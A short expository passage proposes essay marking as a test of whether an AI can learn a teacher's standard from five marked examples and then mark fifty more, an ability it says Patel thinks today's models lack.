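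Essay marking could test whether an AI can learn on the job. A school would give an AI five essays that a teacher had already marked, then ask it to mark fifty more from the same class. The school would need to choose essays on which experienced teachers agree, unlike the physics essays that human markers could not rank consistently. A new colleague could learn much of the teacher's standard from those five examples and a short conversation. If an AI could do the same in any subject, without its makers training it for that school, it would have the ability that Patel thinks today's models lack.
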